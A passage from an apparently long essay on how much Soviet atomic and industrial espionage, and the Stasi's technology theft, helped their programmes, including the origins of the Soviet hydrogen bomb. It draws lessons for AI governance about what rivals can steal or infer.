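The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that the spies saved the Soviets any time. He argues that Soviet scientists checked, rechecked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously that the effort may have cancelled out the benefit, though he accepts that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues in response that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. It also argues that reducing uncertainty matters, because without the stolen data an unlucky wrong turn might have delayed the bomb for years. This response seems right, since scientists who check a correct answer do not have to explore all the wrong ones.

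Participants in the Soviet programme disagreed about how much credit the spies deserved. During the war, Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official, that intelligence had allowed his scientists "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. This is strong evidence because he knew both the stolen material and the state of Soviet research. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version* (1993), reject the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the first Soviet bomb, and suggest that some members of the secret service may have exaggerated their role. Both the physicists and the secret service had reputations to protect. But Khariton, though he defended the physicists' ability, acknowledged elsewhere that intelligence had saved them time.

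The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, but this doesn't show that Soviet physicists could not have designed one themselves. Stalin chose to imitate the American programme because he thought this would be the fastest and most reliable way to get a bomb. The scientists faced arrest if the test failed, so it made sense for them to use a design that had already worked, even if they had a promising one of their own.

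The Soviets' next bomb is better evidence of their ability than the copy. According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, in 1951 they tested a version that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb and was twice as powerful. That supports Holloway's view that they could have had a bomb of their own by about then. However, they had learned a lot from building the copy, and Fuchs had passed on American ideas for improved designs in September 1945, so the 1951 test cannot show what they would have achieved without espionage.

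Another difficulty is that the bomb could not be tested until there was enough plutonium. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one, and the reactor that made plutonium for the bomb started only in June 1948. If Khariton's team would have finished its own design by the middle of 1949, stealing the American design saved no time. Information that helped the reactors start sooner would have brought the test forward.

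Dated records from the Soviet programme could narrow the range. Kurchatov's assessments of each batch of intelligence could show which results his scientists already had when it arrived. The design team's schedules could show whether the design or a lack of plutonium was holding up the bomb in 1949. Laboratory records could show how long it took to check the intelligence, which would test Gordin's argument.

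On present evidence, espionage most plausibly saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Kurchatov's letter to Pervukhin makes it hard to believe that spying saved no time. It may have saved three years, but the wartime programme made poor use of its intelligence, and the supply of plutonium limited how much time a stolen design could save. Perfect security against spies would therefore probably have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

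Even a short delay to the Soviet bomb might have mattered. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening. It argues that without the spies, the Korean War might have come later or not at all. This argument gives the bomb a lot of weight in a decision that had other causes. The United States intervened anyway, and by Rhodes's count the Soviet Union had only five atomic bombs at the end of 1950, against 298 American ones.

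The spies also weakened the American monopoly while it lasted. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, thanks to Fuchs, Soviet leaders knew how few bombs the United States had: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. These were far too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union, and its negotiators took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe years before it had a bomb.

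## What large-scale industrial espionage achieved in the Cold War

The atomic spies stole the secrets of a single project, but by the late 1970s the Soviet Union was stealing Western technology routinely, with a yearly budget and a system for recording what each item was worth. It acquired thousands of secrets a year and still did not catch up completely.

### How the Soviet Union ordered Western technology

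American officials had only scattered evidence of the programme until 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, began photographing its files for French intelligence, which called him Farewell. Vetrov was an engineer who evaluated stolen material for Directorate T, the KGB department that collected science and technology. *The Farewell Dossier*, by Gus Weiss, who worked at the US National Security Council, reports that Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents. They covered what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted, and they named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's operating arm. Weiss also writes that Line X officers joined official Soviet delegations to American companies, and that one visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

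The fullest public description of the Soviet collection system is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Designers in 12 defence industries requested particular documents or pieces of equipment, sometimes naming the Western company that had them. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons and included the ministers in charge of the main defence industries, compiled these requests into a list. It gave each request a priority and a spending limit, then assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), a trade or science body, or the intelligence service of an East European ally.

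In the early 1980s, for instance, the Soviet electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips. Soviet collectors obtained one and engineers copied its design, which saved several hundred man-years of work. The ministries graded what they received, and the VPK reported each year to the Soviet leadership on the requests met and the roubles saved. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that the ministries also had to report regularly on how well they were using the material.

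The agencies brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents a year. Soviet military researchers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. Roughly 90% of the documents were unclassified, but about three quarters of the items that Soviet evaluators rated most significant were probably classified or under export or other controls. Intelligence services obtained about 90% of these most significant items.

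Weiss writes that Line X met two thirds to three quarters of its requests, while the 1985 report puts the share for all the agencies together at about a third a year. Both could be right, because the agencies kept looking for what they had not yet found. If they met a third of the outstanding requests each year, they would have met about 70% of any given set of requests within three years.

A separate Soviet programme bought factory equipment in bulk through dealers and front companies, in breach of Western export controls. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. The VPK's programme showed Soviet engineers how Western devices worked, and this equipment helped them produce their own in quantity.

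### Projects helped and years saved

The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Western technology helped more than 4,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the late 1970s and more than 5,000 a year in the early 1980s. The technology raised the technical level of several thousand projects a year, eliminated or shortened stages of more than a thousand, prompted several hundred new ones and changed the technical approach of about a hundred. Most projects therefore produced something better but did not necessarily finish sooner.

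When espionage saved time, it saved up to two years on research that was well advanced and up to five on research at an early stage. In the best single case, Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them five years in developing radars for their own fighters, along with research that would have cost about $55 million in the United States.

These savings did not speed up rearmament. According to the report, the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons stayed "about the same". Soviet designers evidently used much of what they gained to build more sophisticated weapons. Saving five years on a radar also did not necessarily shorten the Soviet lag by five years, because the engineers might have chosen a simpler radar if they had been working on their own.

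It is unclear whether the programme saved more money than it cost. In the late 1970s the VPK set aside about 500 million roubles a year to buy equipment and documents. It recorded savings of 1.4 billion roubles for 1976–80, an average of 280 million a year. This doesn't prove that the programme lost money, because the agencies may not have spent the whole budget and the recorded savings left out capital costs. But its main benefit was probably better weapons.

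Most of the people who handled these estimates had reasons to want them large. The original figures came from Soviet officials, and the American analysts warned that the savings "may be biased" because managers tended to inflate them to enhance their own role. The analysts still thought the totals were conservative. They worked in or for the CIA, although its name does not appear on the report. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at who had written it when he sent out a copy with the comment, "You may find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

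The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the CIA had directed the study and that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, presented it, claiming that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union". The study called for tighter export controls, and large losses would strengthen the case for them. The count of requests and deliveries is probably fairly reliable, since Soviet officials needed it to run the system. The estimate of years saved is much less reliable, as any such estimate must be.

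### The East German records

East Germany provides a better test because its spying can be compared with its industrial output. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used records of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, to estimate how much its informants in the West benefited the economy. The Stasi's database of scientific and technical intelligence survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1968 to 1989, each with its date, source and keywords describing the contents.

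Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in the working paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, explain the method in detail. They used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds of these items concerned computers and electronics. They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, which measures how much it produced from given amounts of labour and capital, in both East and West Germany. The central question was whether a sector that received more stolen information over three years closed more of its gap with West Germany over the next three. In simplified form, their equation is:

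$$\Delta \ln\left(\frac{A_W}{A_E}\right) = \rho\,\frac{S}{Y} + \eta P - \theta \ln\left(\frac{A_W}{A_E}\right) + \text{sector effects} + \text{year effects}$$

Here $A_W$ and $A_E$ are West and East German productivity, $S$ is the number of stolen items, $Y$ is East German output in the sector, and $P$ is the difference between the two countries in patent applications relative to output, which stands in for ordinary research. The sector and year effects remove lasting differences between sectors and events that affected all sectors at once. A negative $\rho$ means theft narrowed the productivity gap. In the working paper $\rho$ was −0.049, so a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points, measured in logarithms.

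The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. If it spied on technologies that the East German government was already investing in heavily, gains from that investment would look like gains from espionage. Glitz and Meyersson used two tests to address this problem. The first used only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, before later changes in the government's priorities. The second used cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting, for reasons that probably had little to do with the sector's prospects in East Germany. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the basic comparison. They also found that Stasi information had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if the benefit to East Germany came from the theft.

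These checks make the effect hard to dismiss, but its size is less certain. The published study concludes that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The working paper's estimate was much smaller. It put West German productivity 189% above East German productivity in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, which would make the ratio only about 2% lower. The estimated size depends a good deal on the method of calculation, because the data cover just 16 sectors and the East German accounts are reconstructed.

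Glitz and Meyersson also found that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The Soviet grades show a similar pattern, since evaluators rated only 5–10% of fulfilled requests as highly significant. East Germany's gains were largest in sectors already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could make better use of what they received. This fits the complaint in The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. Countries seem to gain least from theft in the fields where they are furthest behind.

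### How copying can keep a follower behind

Theft narrowed some gaps considerably. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because of equipment the Soviet Union had acquired illegally. Weiss, however, cites the physicist Roald Sagdeev, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, as saying that the Soviet Union lagged by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The two figures may refer to different products, but they were also used to make different cases, since the Pentagon was warning that theft worked and Weiss was explaining how the Soviet Union lost.

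Even on the more favourable estimate, the CIA's analysts saw little chance that the Soviet Union could rely less on Western technology in the 1980s or 1990s without falling further behind. The Soviet Union could keep its weapons adequate, but it looked to the West for new ideas.

Copying alone could not close the gap. Suppose a follower needs five years to obtain a new product, work out how to make it and start production. Its products will stay five years behind, however many it copies. Better spies might cut the delay to four years, but not to nothing, because the follower can't copy a product until it exists. The holder can therefore lose thousands of secrets and keep its lead, as long as it keeps inventing.

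The East German attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip shows how the delay built up. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state company with its own Stasi branch office, applied for documents and samples. The deliveries Glitz and Meyersson list from the Stasi's records arrived between May and September 1988. The industry introduced a new generation of memory chips about every three years, so half a generation had passed before the engineers had even this material.

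Copying was also getting harder. Soviet engineers had copied an Intel microprocessor closely, even keeping most of its part number. To copy later chips, they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how these fitted together and master the manufacturing steps. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected this to widen the Soviet lag again.

The more serious charge is that copying weakens a country's ability to invent. Copying takes money and engineers away from original research, and an industry that adopts a rival's design tends to need the rival's next design as well. For example, the Soviet Union modelled its Ryad computers on IBM's, and the VPK then asked for information on new IBM projects. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, argued that East Germany's espionage programme failed because it drew resources away from the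 country's own innovation and because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs.

Glitz and Meyersson disagree that the programme failed, but their results partly support her on research. They found that espionage tended to crowd out ordinary research and development, as measured by patent applications. In an article quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

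Patents are an imperfect measure here because an engineer who spends three years getting a stolen chip design to work may learn a great deal and have nothing new to patent. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024) provides some evidence that this happened. It traced over 25,000 East German inventors after 1990, when most of their old employers closed or changed hands. Those from fields that espionage had supplied with Western knowledge were more likely to move to a new organisation and continue patenting. Copying may have reduced what East Germany invented at the time while keeping its engineers' skills up to date.

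A follower that relies on copying is also vulnerable if the holder finds out. In January 1982 Weiss proposed that the CIA use the Farewell documents to feed Line X altered products that would pass inspection and fail later. He writes that defective chips got into Soviet military equipment, that faulty turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and that the Soviet Union never detected the operation. Since the idea was his, his account of its success needs independent support. A follower also runs the more ordinary risk of suddenly losing its supply of secrets. Weiss reports that Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources.

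### Would the Soviet Union have lagged anyway?

The Soviet Union's heavy copying didn't necessarily keep it behind, since countries copy because they are behind. The CIA's analysts blamed the lag on poor incentives, inflexible bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. Weiss, who praises Soviet pure science and rocketry, similarly says that managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products. East German inventors also had weak incentives. Hünermund and Hipp explain that every state enterprise could use an employee's invention, for which the employee received a single payment of at most two months' salary.

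On this view, copying was a sensible response to an economy that was bad at innovation, and the lag would have been longer without it. In electronics, for example, the 2017 working paper put West German productivity 416% above the East German level in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562% above that level without espionage.

The patent results are the best evidence that copying itself did some harm. They compare sectors within the same planned economy, so the general failings of central planning cannot easily explain why patenting fell where espionage increased. But the productivity estimates cover only the following three years, and the damage from neglected research could take much longer to appear. Comparing the later work of design bureaus that copied heavily with the work of similar bureaus that did not would help show how large the damage was.

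Soviet tanks show that copying need not weaken invention. The armour and electro-optics industry was among the heaviest users of Western material, yet the Pentagon's report rated Soviet tank technology as roughly equal to the West's or slightly better. Tank designers used stolen ideas to improve weapons they already knew how to build. In microelectronics, where the Soviet Union had much less of its own to build on, the same methods left it years behind.

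## The hydrogen bomb: theft, fallout or independent invention

The first Soviet fission bomb was a copy, but the origin of the two-stage hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in November 1955 is less clear. Spies may have supplied the central idea, Soviet scientists may have inferred it from the radioactive debris of American tests, or they may have thought of it themselves.

Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the American design for the hydrogen bomb early in 1951, combining compression, staging and radiation implosion. Soviet physicists put the same ideas together in March or April 1954. They called the result the Third Idea because two earlier ideas had gone into the "layer cake" bomb they tested in 1953. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, described Teller's discovery as "a stroke of genius, which does not occur in the normal development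 of ideas". In *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, published in Scientific American, the historian of science Gennady Gorelik asks how it could then have occurred to several Soviet physicists at once, three years later.

### Bethe and Teller on what Fuchs gave away

In April 1946 Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, and he left for Britain two months later. At the time, Teller's group was working on a design called the classical Super. In 1950, after President Truman had committed the United States to building a hydrogen bomb, calculations by Ulam and others showed that the classical Super was very unlikely to work.

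In a secret history in May 1952, Bethe wrote that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong", and that a Soviet programme built on Fuchs's information must therefore have failed too. He also thought the Americans had reached the right design through a series of accidents that the Soviet Union was unlikely to repeat. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a partly declassified copy of this history.

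Teller disagreed in a secret reply that August, which *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes at length. He called the invention of 1951 "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946". He pointed out that the principle of radiation implosion had been stated at the 1946 conference, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not. Fuchs had helped to invent it, and in May 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a patent on a design that used it.

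Neither Teller nor Bethe knew what Fuchs had actually handed over. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that politics shaped both their arguments. If Teller was right, the Soviet Union might be ahead, and Robert Oppenheimer and others who had resisted his project after the war had squandered an American lead. Oppenheimer's resistance had been sensible if Bethe was right. The dispute oddly led Bethe to praise Teller's discovery as genius, while Teller testified in 1954 that it was "neither a great achievement nor a brilliant one".

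### The stolen idea that nobody used

Documents released in Russia in the 1990s settled much of that question. German Goncharov, a physicist who had worked on the 1955 bomb, used them to write a history, which he introduced in *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996). He is plainly proud of the Soviet achievement, but he also describes in detail what the spies supplied, so his account can't be dismissed as patriotism.

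The Soviet Union did not have to steal the general idea of a hydrogen bomb. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* recounts that the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested it to Igor Kurchatov in September 1945, without knowing that Kurchatov already had intelligence reports about American work on it. The following month The Times of London reported a British physicist's claim that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was now possible. When Terletsky questioned Niels Bohr that November, Bohr called such a bomb "unreal". The Soviet leadership concentrated on the fission bomb, though from 1946 a small group under the theorist Yakov Zeldovich studied a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Tube, based on the classical Super.

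On 13 March 1948, in London, Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the classical Super that included radiation implosion. Goncharov identifies the Soviet officer who met him as Alexander Feklisov. However, in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) reports hearing another intelligence officer, Vladimir Barkovsky, tell a 1996 conference that he had collected the papers himself. The two accounts agree on the date and on what Fuchs supplied.

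Stalin and Beria received a translation of the papers in April and took it as evidence that the United States was making great progress. In fact, the American crash programme was almost two years away, and the design in the papers would not work. In June the Soviet government ordered research on a hydrogen bomb and gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to form a second group of theorists, under Igor Tamm. One of its members was Andrei Sakharov, then in his twenties. By the autumn he had come up with the layer cake, an alternative to the Tube.

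The Soviets did not use Fuchs's most valuable idea, radiation implosion, for six years. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* bases its explanation on a December 1950 report by Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory. Khariton's scientists wanted to solve the problem for which Fuchs had proposed the idea, but they thought a simpler method would do, so they kept his as a backup and never analysed it. The Americans had been almost as slow, taking five years to see what else the idea could do.

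Soviet secrecy made it less likely that anyone would notice the mistake. Zeldovich had permission to read the 1948 papers, but the members of his Moscow group and Tamm's group did not. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm and one of Zeldovich's colleagues see nuclear reaction measurements that spies had obtained. Two officials advised against showing intelligence papers to "extra" people and suggested sending the numbers without naming the source. The physicists received them on 27 April, twelve days after the American journal Physical Review had published similar data.

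Bethe was right that Fuchs's information misled the Soviet Union, since Zeldovich's group worked on the Tube until the end of 1953, more than three years after American calculations had given unfavourable results for that design. Teller was also right that the information contained an essential part of the answer. Its main benefit was probably organisational, because it led to the creation of Tamm's group 20 months before Truman's announcement of January 1950. That announcement would surely have prompted a bigger Soviet effort anyway. Within about a month of it, the Soviet government had ordered work on both the layer cake and the Tube. Fuchs therefore gave the Soviet Union a head start of roughly 20 months at most, and the years spent on the Tube offset at least some of it.

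De Geer also reports a claim that espionage helped the Americans. Arnold Kramish, who had been the American atomic agency's liaison to the CIA, told De Geer that he gave Ulam intelligence about Soviet experiments on compressing fusion fuel shortly before the breakthrough of 1951. Kramish believed this led to Ulam's idea. The claim rests on his recollection, reported at second hand, and no other evidence is known to support it.

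### What the debris could have revealed

The first American test of a two-stage device, called Mike, took place on 1 November 1952 and scattered debris through the atmosphere. Hirsch and Mathews argue that skilled scientists could have learned from the mix of heavy elements in this debris that the fusion fuel had been enormously compressed. Bethe told them that this compression was the "key to the whole business" and that the debris could "definitely" have helped the Soviet Union. When they asked whether Soviet scientists would have needed about three years to absorb the information and build a bomb, he agreed but added, "I can't prove it." Hirsch and Mathews also say they do not know whether Soviet scientists used the debris.

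There is good evidence that debris from a test can reveal a bomb's design. Vannevar Bush, who headed the panel that reviewed the evidence of the first Soviet fission test, testified that the evidence had revealed the type of bomb and how it was built. In 1953 a panel under Bethe worked out from debris that the Soviet "layer cake" bomb had only one stage. Bush had urged the government to postpone the American Mike test, partly because he was sure it would help the Soviet Union. The custodian of a scientific AI might face a similar problem if it released new drugs or materials, because rivals could analyse them without seeing the AI.

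The dates make it hard to believe that Mike's debris gave away the secret. A month after the test, according to Goncharov, Beria told his officials that the Americans had apparently tested something like the layer cake, and urged them to finish their own. A year after that, the government ordered a larger layer cake. Soviet scientists conceived the Third Idea in the spring of 1954 and tested it about 20 months later. The three-year interval that impressed Bethe therefore includes well over a year in which nobody seems to have acted on anything learned from the debris.

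The debris also could not have supplied the idea that the Soviet scientists most needed. They already knew that compression would help, and Sakharov's first report on the layer cake, in January 1949, had even raised the possibility of compressing it with a second fission charge. But they lacked a good way to do this, and evidence of strong compression would not have shown them how the Americans had achieved it, though it could have encouraged them to look harder.

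A Soviet physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article in 1991 to prompt a response from the country's weapons scientists. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov responded five years later, after officials had lifted some restrictions, in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Khariton insisted that the hydrogen bomb was home-grown. At a 2009 discussion reported in the Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?*, the historian David Holloway also rejected the theory about Mike's debris as "not true."

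At the same event, the Cold War historian Mark Kramer suggested that Soviet scientists made the discovery themselves, helped by debris from a later American test, Bravo, on 1 March 1954. This fits the date of the discovery better. But they would have had to collect the debris, analyse it and draw the right conclusion within weeks, and no known document shows that they did.

### From the layer cake to the Third Idea

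American experts have usually treated the layer cake as a dead end. Bethe called it "a glorified booster", meaning a fission bomb made more powerful by fusion. Wellerstein and Geist argue that this view underrates the weapon. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, an aircraft could carry it, and its designers expected to make much larger versions.

The layer cake's main weakness was that conventional explosives could not compress it enough, which gave its designers a reason to look for something stronger. On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a memo proposing to use an atomic bomb to compress a layer cake. Wellerstein and Geist see this as a plausible origin of the Third Idea, with the layer cake becoming the second stage of a larger weapon. Goncharov's account supports them, although he credits a colleague, Viktor Davidenko, with pressing the theorists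 from 1952 to consider two stages.

The memo is the best evidence in the dispute because it has a date and shows how much its authors understood. They had the ideas of compression and staging but, as Goncharov points out, had not seen that radiation could do the compressing. If Soviet intelligence had already learned the full American secret from a spy or a laboratory, the two leading theorists still did not know it 14 months after Mike.

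The layer cake probably also made the new bomb quicker to build. The Soviet Union took about 20 months to get from the Third Idea to a test, as long as the Americans took to get from Teller and Ulam's breakthrough to Mike. But Mike was an experimental apparatus weighing some 80 tons, while the Soviet bomb was dropped from an aircraft. De Geer thinks, however, that Sakharov's preoccupation with the layer cake delayed the discovery, and Goncharov says that the order for a larger version diverted the theorists. Both effects are plausible, since work on the layer cake could have taught the theorists a great deal while also taking time away from the search for a better design.

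Nobody has found a document that records how the Soviet physicists took the last step. Goncharov explains that work moved too fast for anyone to write papers claiming priority. A report from August 1954 credits a team effort by Zeldovich, Sakharov and their younger colleague Yuri Trutnev. One of Sakharov's associates remembered him calling the theorists together to present the crucial insight, but one of Zeldovich's remembered Zeldovich bursting into his study with it. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that several people, including him, had apparently thought of it at the same time.

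Goncharov thinks that news of Bravo pushed Soviet scientists towards a two-stage bomb. It proved that the Americans had an effective design, and the Soviet scientists had by then given up on the Tube and were losing faith in a larger layer cake, so only a two-stage bomb was left. Gorelik objects that there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed in 1954 how much more powerful Bravo was than their own bomb. The January memo also counts against Goncharov's view, because it shows them turning to two stages before Bravo, though the news may have made them pursue the idea harder.

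In Gorelik's own reconstruction, Sakharov found the answer without ever seeing Fuchs's papers. When Sakharov explained it, Zeldovich recognised the idea he had overlooked in 1948 and added some details from the papers without saying where they came from. Sakharov would then have believed that Zeldovich had been close to the same discovery. This would explain why Sakharov was so vague about who deserved the credit, but Gorelik admits that his evidence is circumstantial.

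Accounts differ on whether Sakharov had seen Fuchs's ideas. Goncharov infers from a work plan of June 1949 that Sakharov already knew of them. Tamm, Sakharov's supervisor, got access to the 1948 papers in 1950 and could have passed something on. But Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that it had only recently occurred to him that the Tube might have come from intelligence, which would be a strange remark if he had read the reports. He still felt bound to protect state secrets when he wrote it, so the remark isn't conclusive.

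### The claim of a later spy

*The Nuclear Express* (2009), by the former weapons designer Thomas Reed and the Los Alamos physicist Danny Stillman, blames an unidentified Soviet agent at Los Alamos. They call him Perseus, a name already given to a supposed wartime spy. They argue that he needed to pass on only the words "radiation implosion". Kramer complained that the book has no footnotes and barely indicates how they reached this conclusion. Holloway saw no real evidence for it.

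Lev Feoktistov, a participant who worked closely with Zeldovich, shared the suspicion because he thought the Third Idea had arrived too suddenly to be entirely Soviet. He said that no drawings or accurate data had come from outside, but that a few words from a well-placed spy would have been enough for men as able as Zeldovich and Sakharov. A hint that small might leave no trace in the archives, so the lack of archival evidence can't rule it out. But the idea's sudden arrival is weak evidence for a spy, because the theorists had been working on nearly the same design since January.

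Wellerstein and Geist give two reasons to doubt that there was a later spy. The first is that the Russian security services have never claimed such a success, though they could have used it to discredit Sakharov, who became a famous dissident. They might have kept quiet to protect an agent, however. The second, more convincing reason is that even after designing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle. They would have known if they had received a tip from Los Alamos.

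Independent invention is the best explanation for the final step, though Fuchs's reports had helped create the group that took it. It accounts for the failed designs, the January memo and the later uncertainty about American bombs. Zeldovich may still have remembered Fuchs's papers at the crucial moment, and a register showing who consulted them in early 1954 would help to settle that.

The American tests may have helped the Soviet Union most by showing that a very powerful hydrogen bomb could be built, and keeping the design secret could not hide explosions that large. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who knew Sakharov, suggested that knowing such a bomb was possible might have been stimulus enough, and Holloway agreed. Herbert York, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought it very probable that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without the 1952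 test.

### Britain, China and France

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs himself returned to Britain's nuclear programme in 1946. Yet Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the British got the key idea for the hydrogen bomb from the debris of the Soviet test of 1955. The United States had given them samples because it wanted their opinion. Bethe said he had heard this from the British in 1960, but he was recalling the conversation almost 30 years later. If he was right, the British had been no quicker than anyone else to see the value of the ideas of 1946. They first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, two years after the Soviet test.

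France received no debris from the United States. According to Bethe, it at first collected its own samples on the ground, which worked less well than American methods, and it "took the French forever" to get a hydrogen bomb. France took eight years from its first fission test, compared with five for Britain. The longer delay fits the idea that debris matters, but France may also have given the project less priority.

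China tested its first fission bomb in 1964 and needed only three more years to build a hydrogen bomb, a speed Bethe called "a puzzle to which I have no solution". By 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union had moved their tests underground, which Teller said had completely dried up debris as a source of information. China could have kept older samples or received other help, but its success makes it unlikely that a country needed fresh debris to build a hydrogen bomb quickly. All three countries also knew from the start that such a bomb was possible, so this knowledge alone cannot explain why France took more than twice as long as China.

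## What rivals can work out for themselves

Soviet physicists probably took the last step to the hydrogen bomb by themselves, and such independent invention isn't unusual. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. According to a summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

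In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. One piece of evidence was that the English scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unknown when he died, and other people made them again.

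This probably happens because researchers in a field work from the same published science. When someone publishes the last missing piece, several groups can see the next step at once. But a custodian needs to know how long a rival will take to make the second discovery, and Merton's claim would hold even if the second discovery came fifty years after the first.

### The chain reaction in 1939

The nuclear chain reaction was hard to think of before fission was discovered. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the idea in 1933 and kept it secret by transferring his patent application to the British Navy. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had it independently in 1934. Ord counts nobody else until news of fission spread in January 1939, when three more physicists saw the possibility within about a week.

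Szilard then tried to stop physicists from publishing the measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. He came close to succeeding, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In March, teams in Paris and at Columbia University in New York both found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which could split further nuclei. The French published at once, but the Columbia team asked its journal to wait. On 31 March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose that journals record the date of each paper but delay printing it, and that cooperating laboratories exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival American team supported the plan.

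The French refused, and on 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Their number was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon approached their governments, which began supporting research.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris disliked secrecy on principle and thought it was futile, because other laboratories would surely publish first. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia, assumed that every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission. Yet Weart found that only these two teams were doing this kind of experiment at the time. Their belief that secrecy was impossible was therefore one reason the results did not stay secret. An agreement between them to withhold results would have gained some time, though perhaps not much, since German and Soviet physicists also understood why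 the question mattered.

### The value of knowing that something works

A government considering a bomb project had to decide how much to spend without knowing how much would be enough. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which the losers also pay their bids. If $V$ is the value of having the bomb, $C$ the cost of trying and $p$ the chance of success, the project is worthwhile only if

$$pV > C$$

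To justify an attempt with a one in ten chance of success, the bomb has to be worth more than ten times the cost of the attempt, but only slightly more than the cost if success is nearly certain. A rival who learns that the technology works can therefore justify a far larger effort, even if he learns nothing about how it works.

Doubt held back the Soviet programme during the war. The physicist Georgi Flerov complained in a letter to Stalin in April 1942 that the main argument against uranium was that it would be too good to be true: "Nature seldom proves favorable to man." The letter is quoted in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*.

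Soviet work on reactors shows how much scientists can do once they know an answer exists. In 1940 Soviet physicists concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they had no means of making. They had considered only one way of arranging the materials. In 1943 spies reported that American and British scientists were working on reactors that used natural uranium. The Soviet physicists looked at the problem again and, according to Ord, found a better arrangement almost immediately.

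Hiroshima removed any doubt that an atomic bomb could work, but the Soviet bomb program also expanded rapidly afterward for other reasons. The bombing showed how powerful the weapon was and that the United States would use it, and the end of the war freed people and money for the work. We therefore can't tell from the expansion how much the proof of feasibility mattered by itself.

### The Smyth Report

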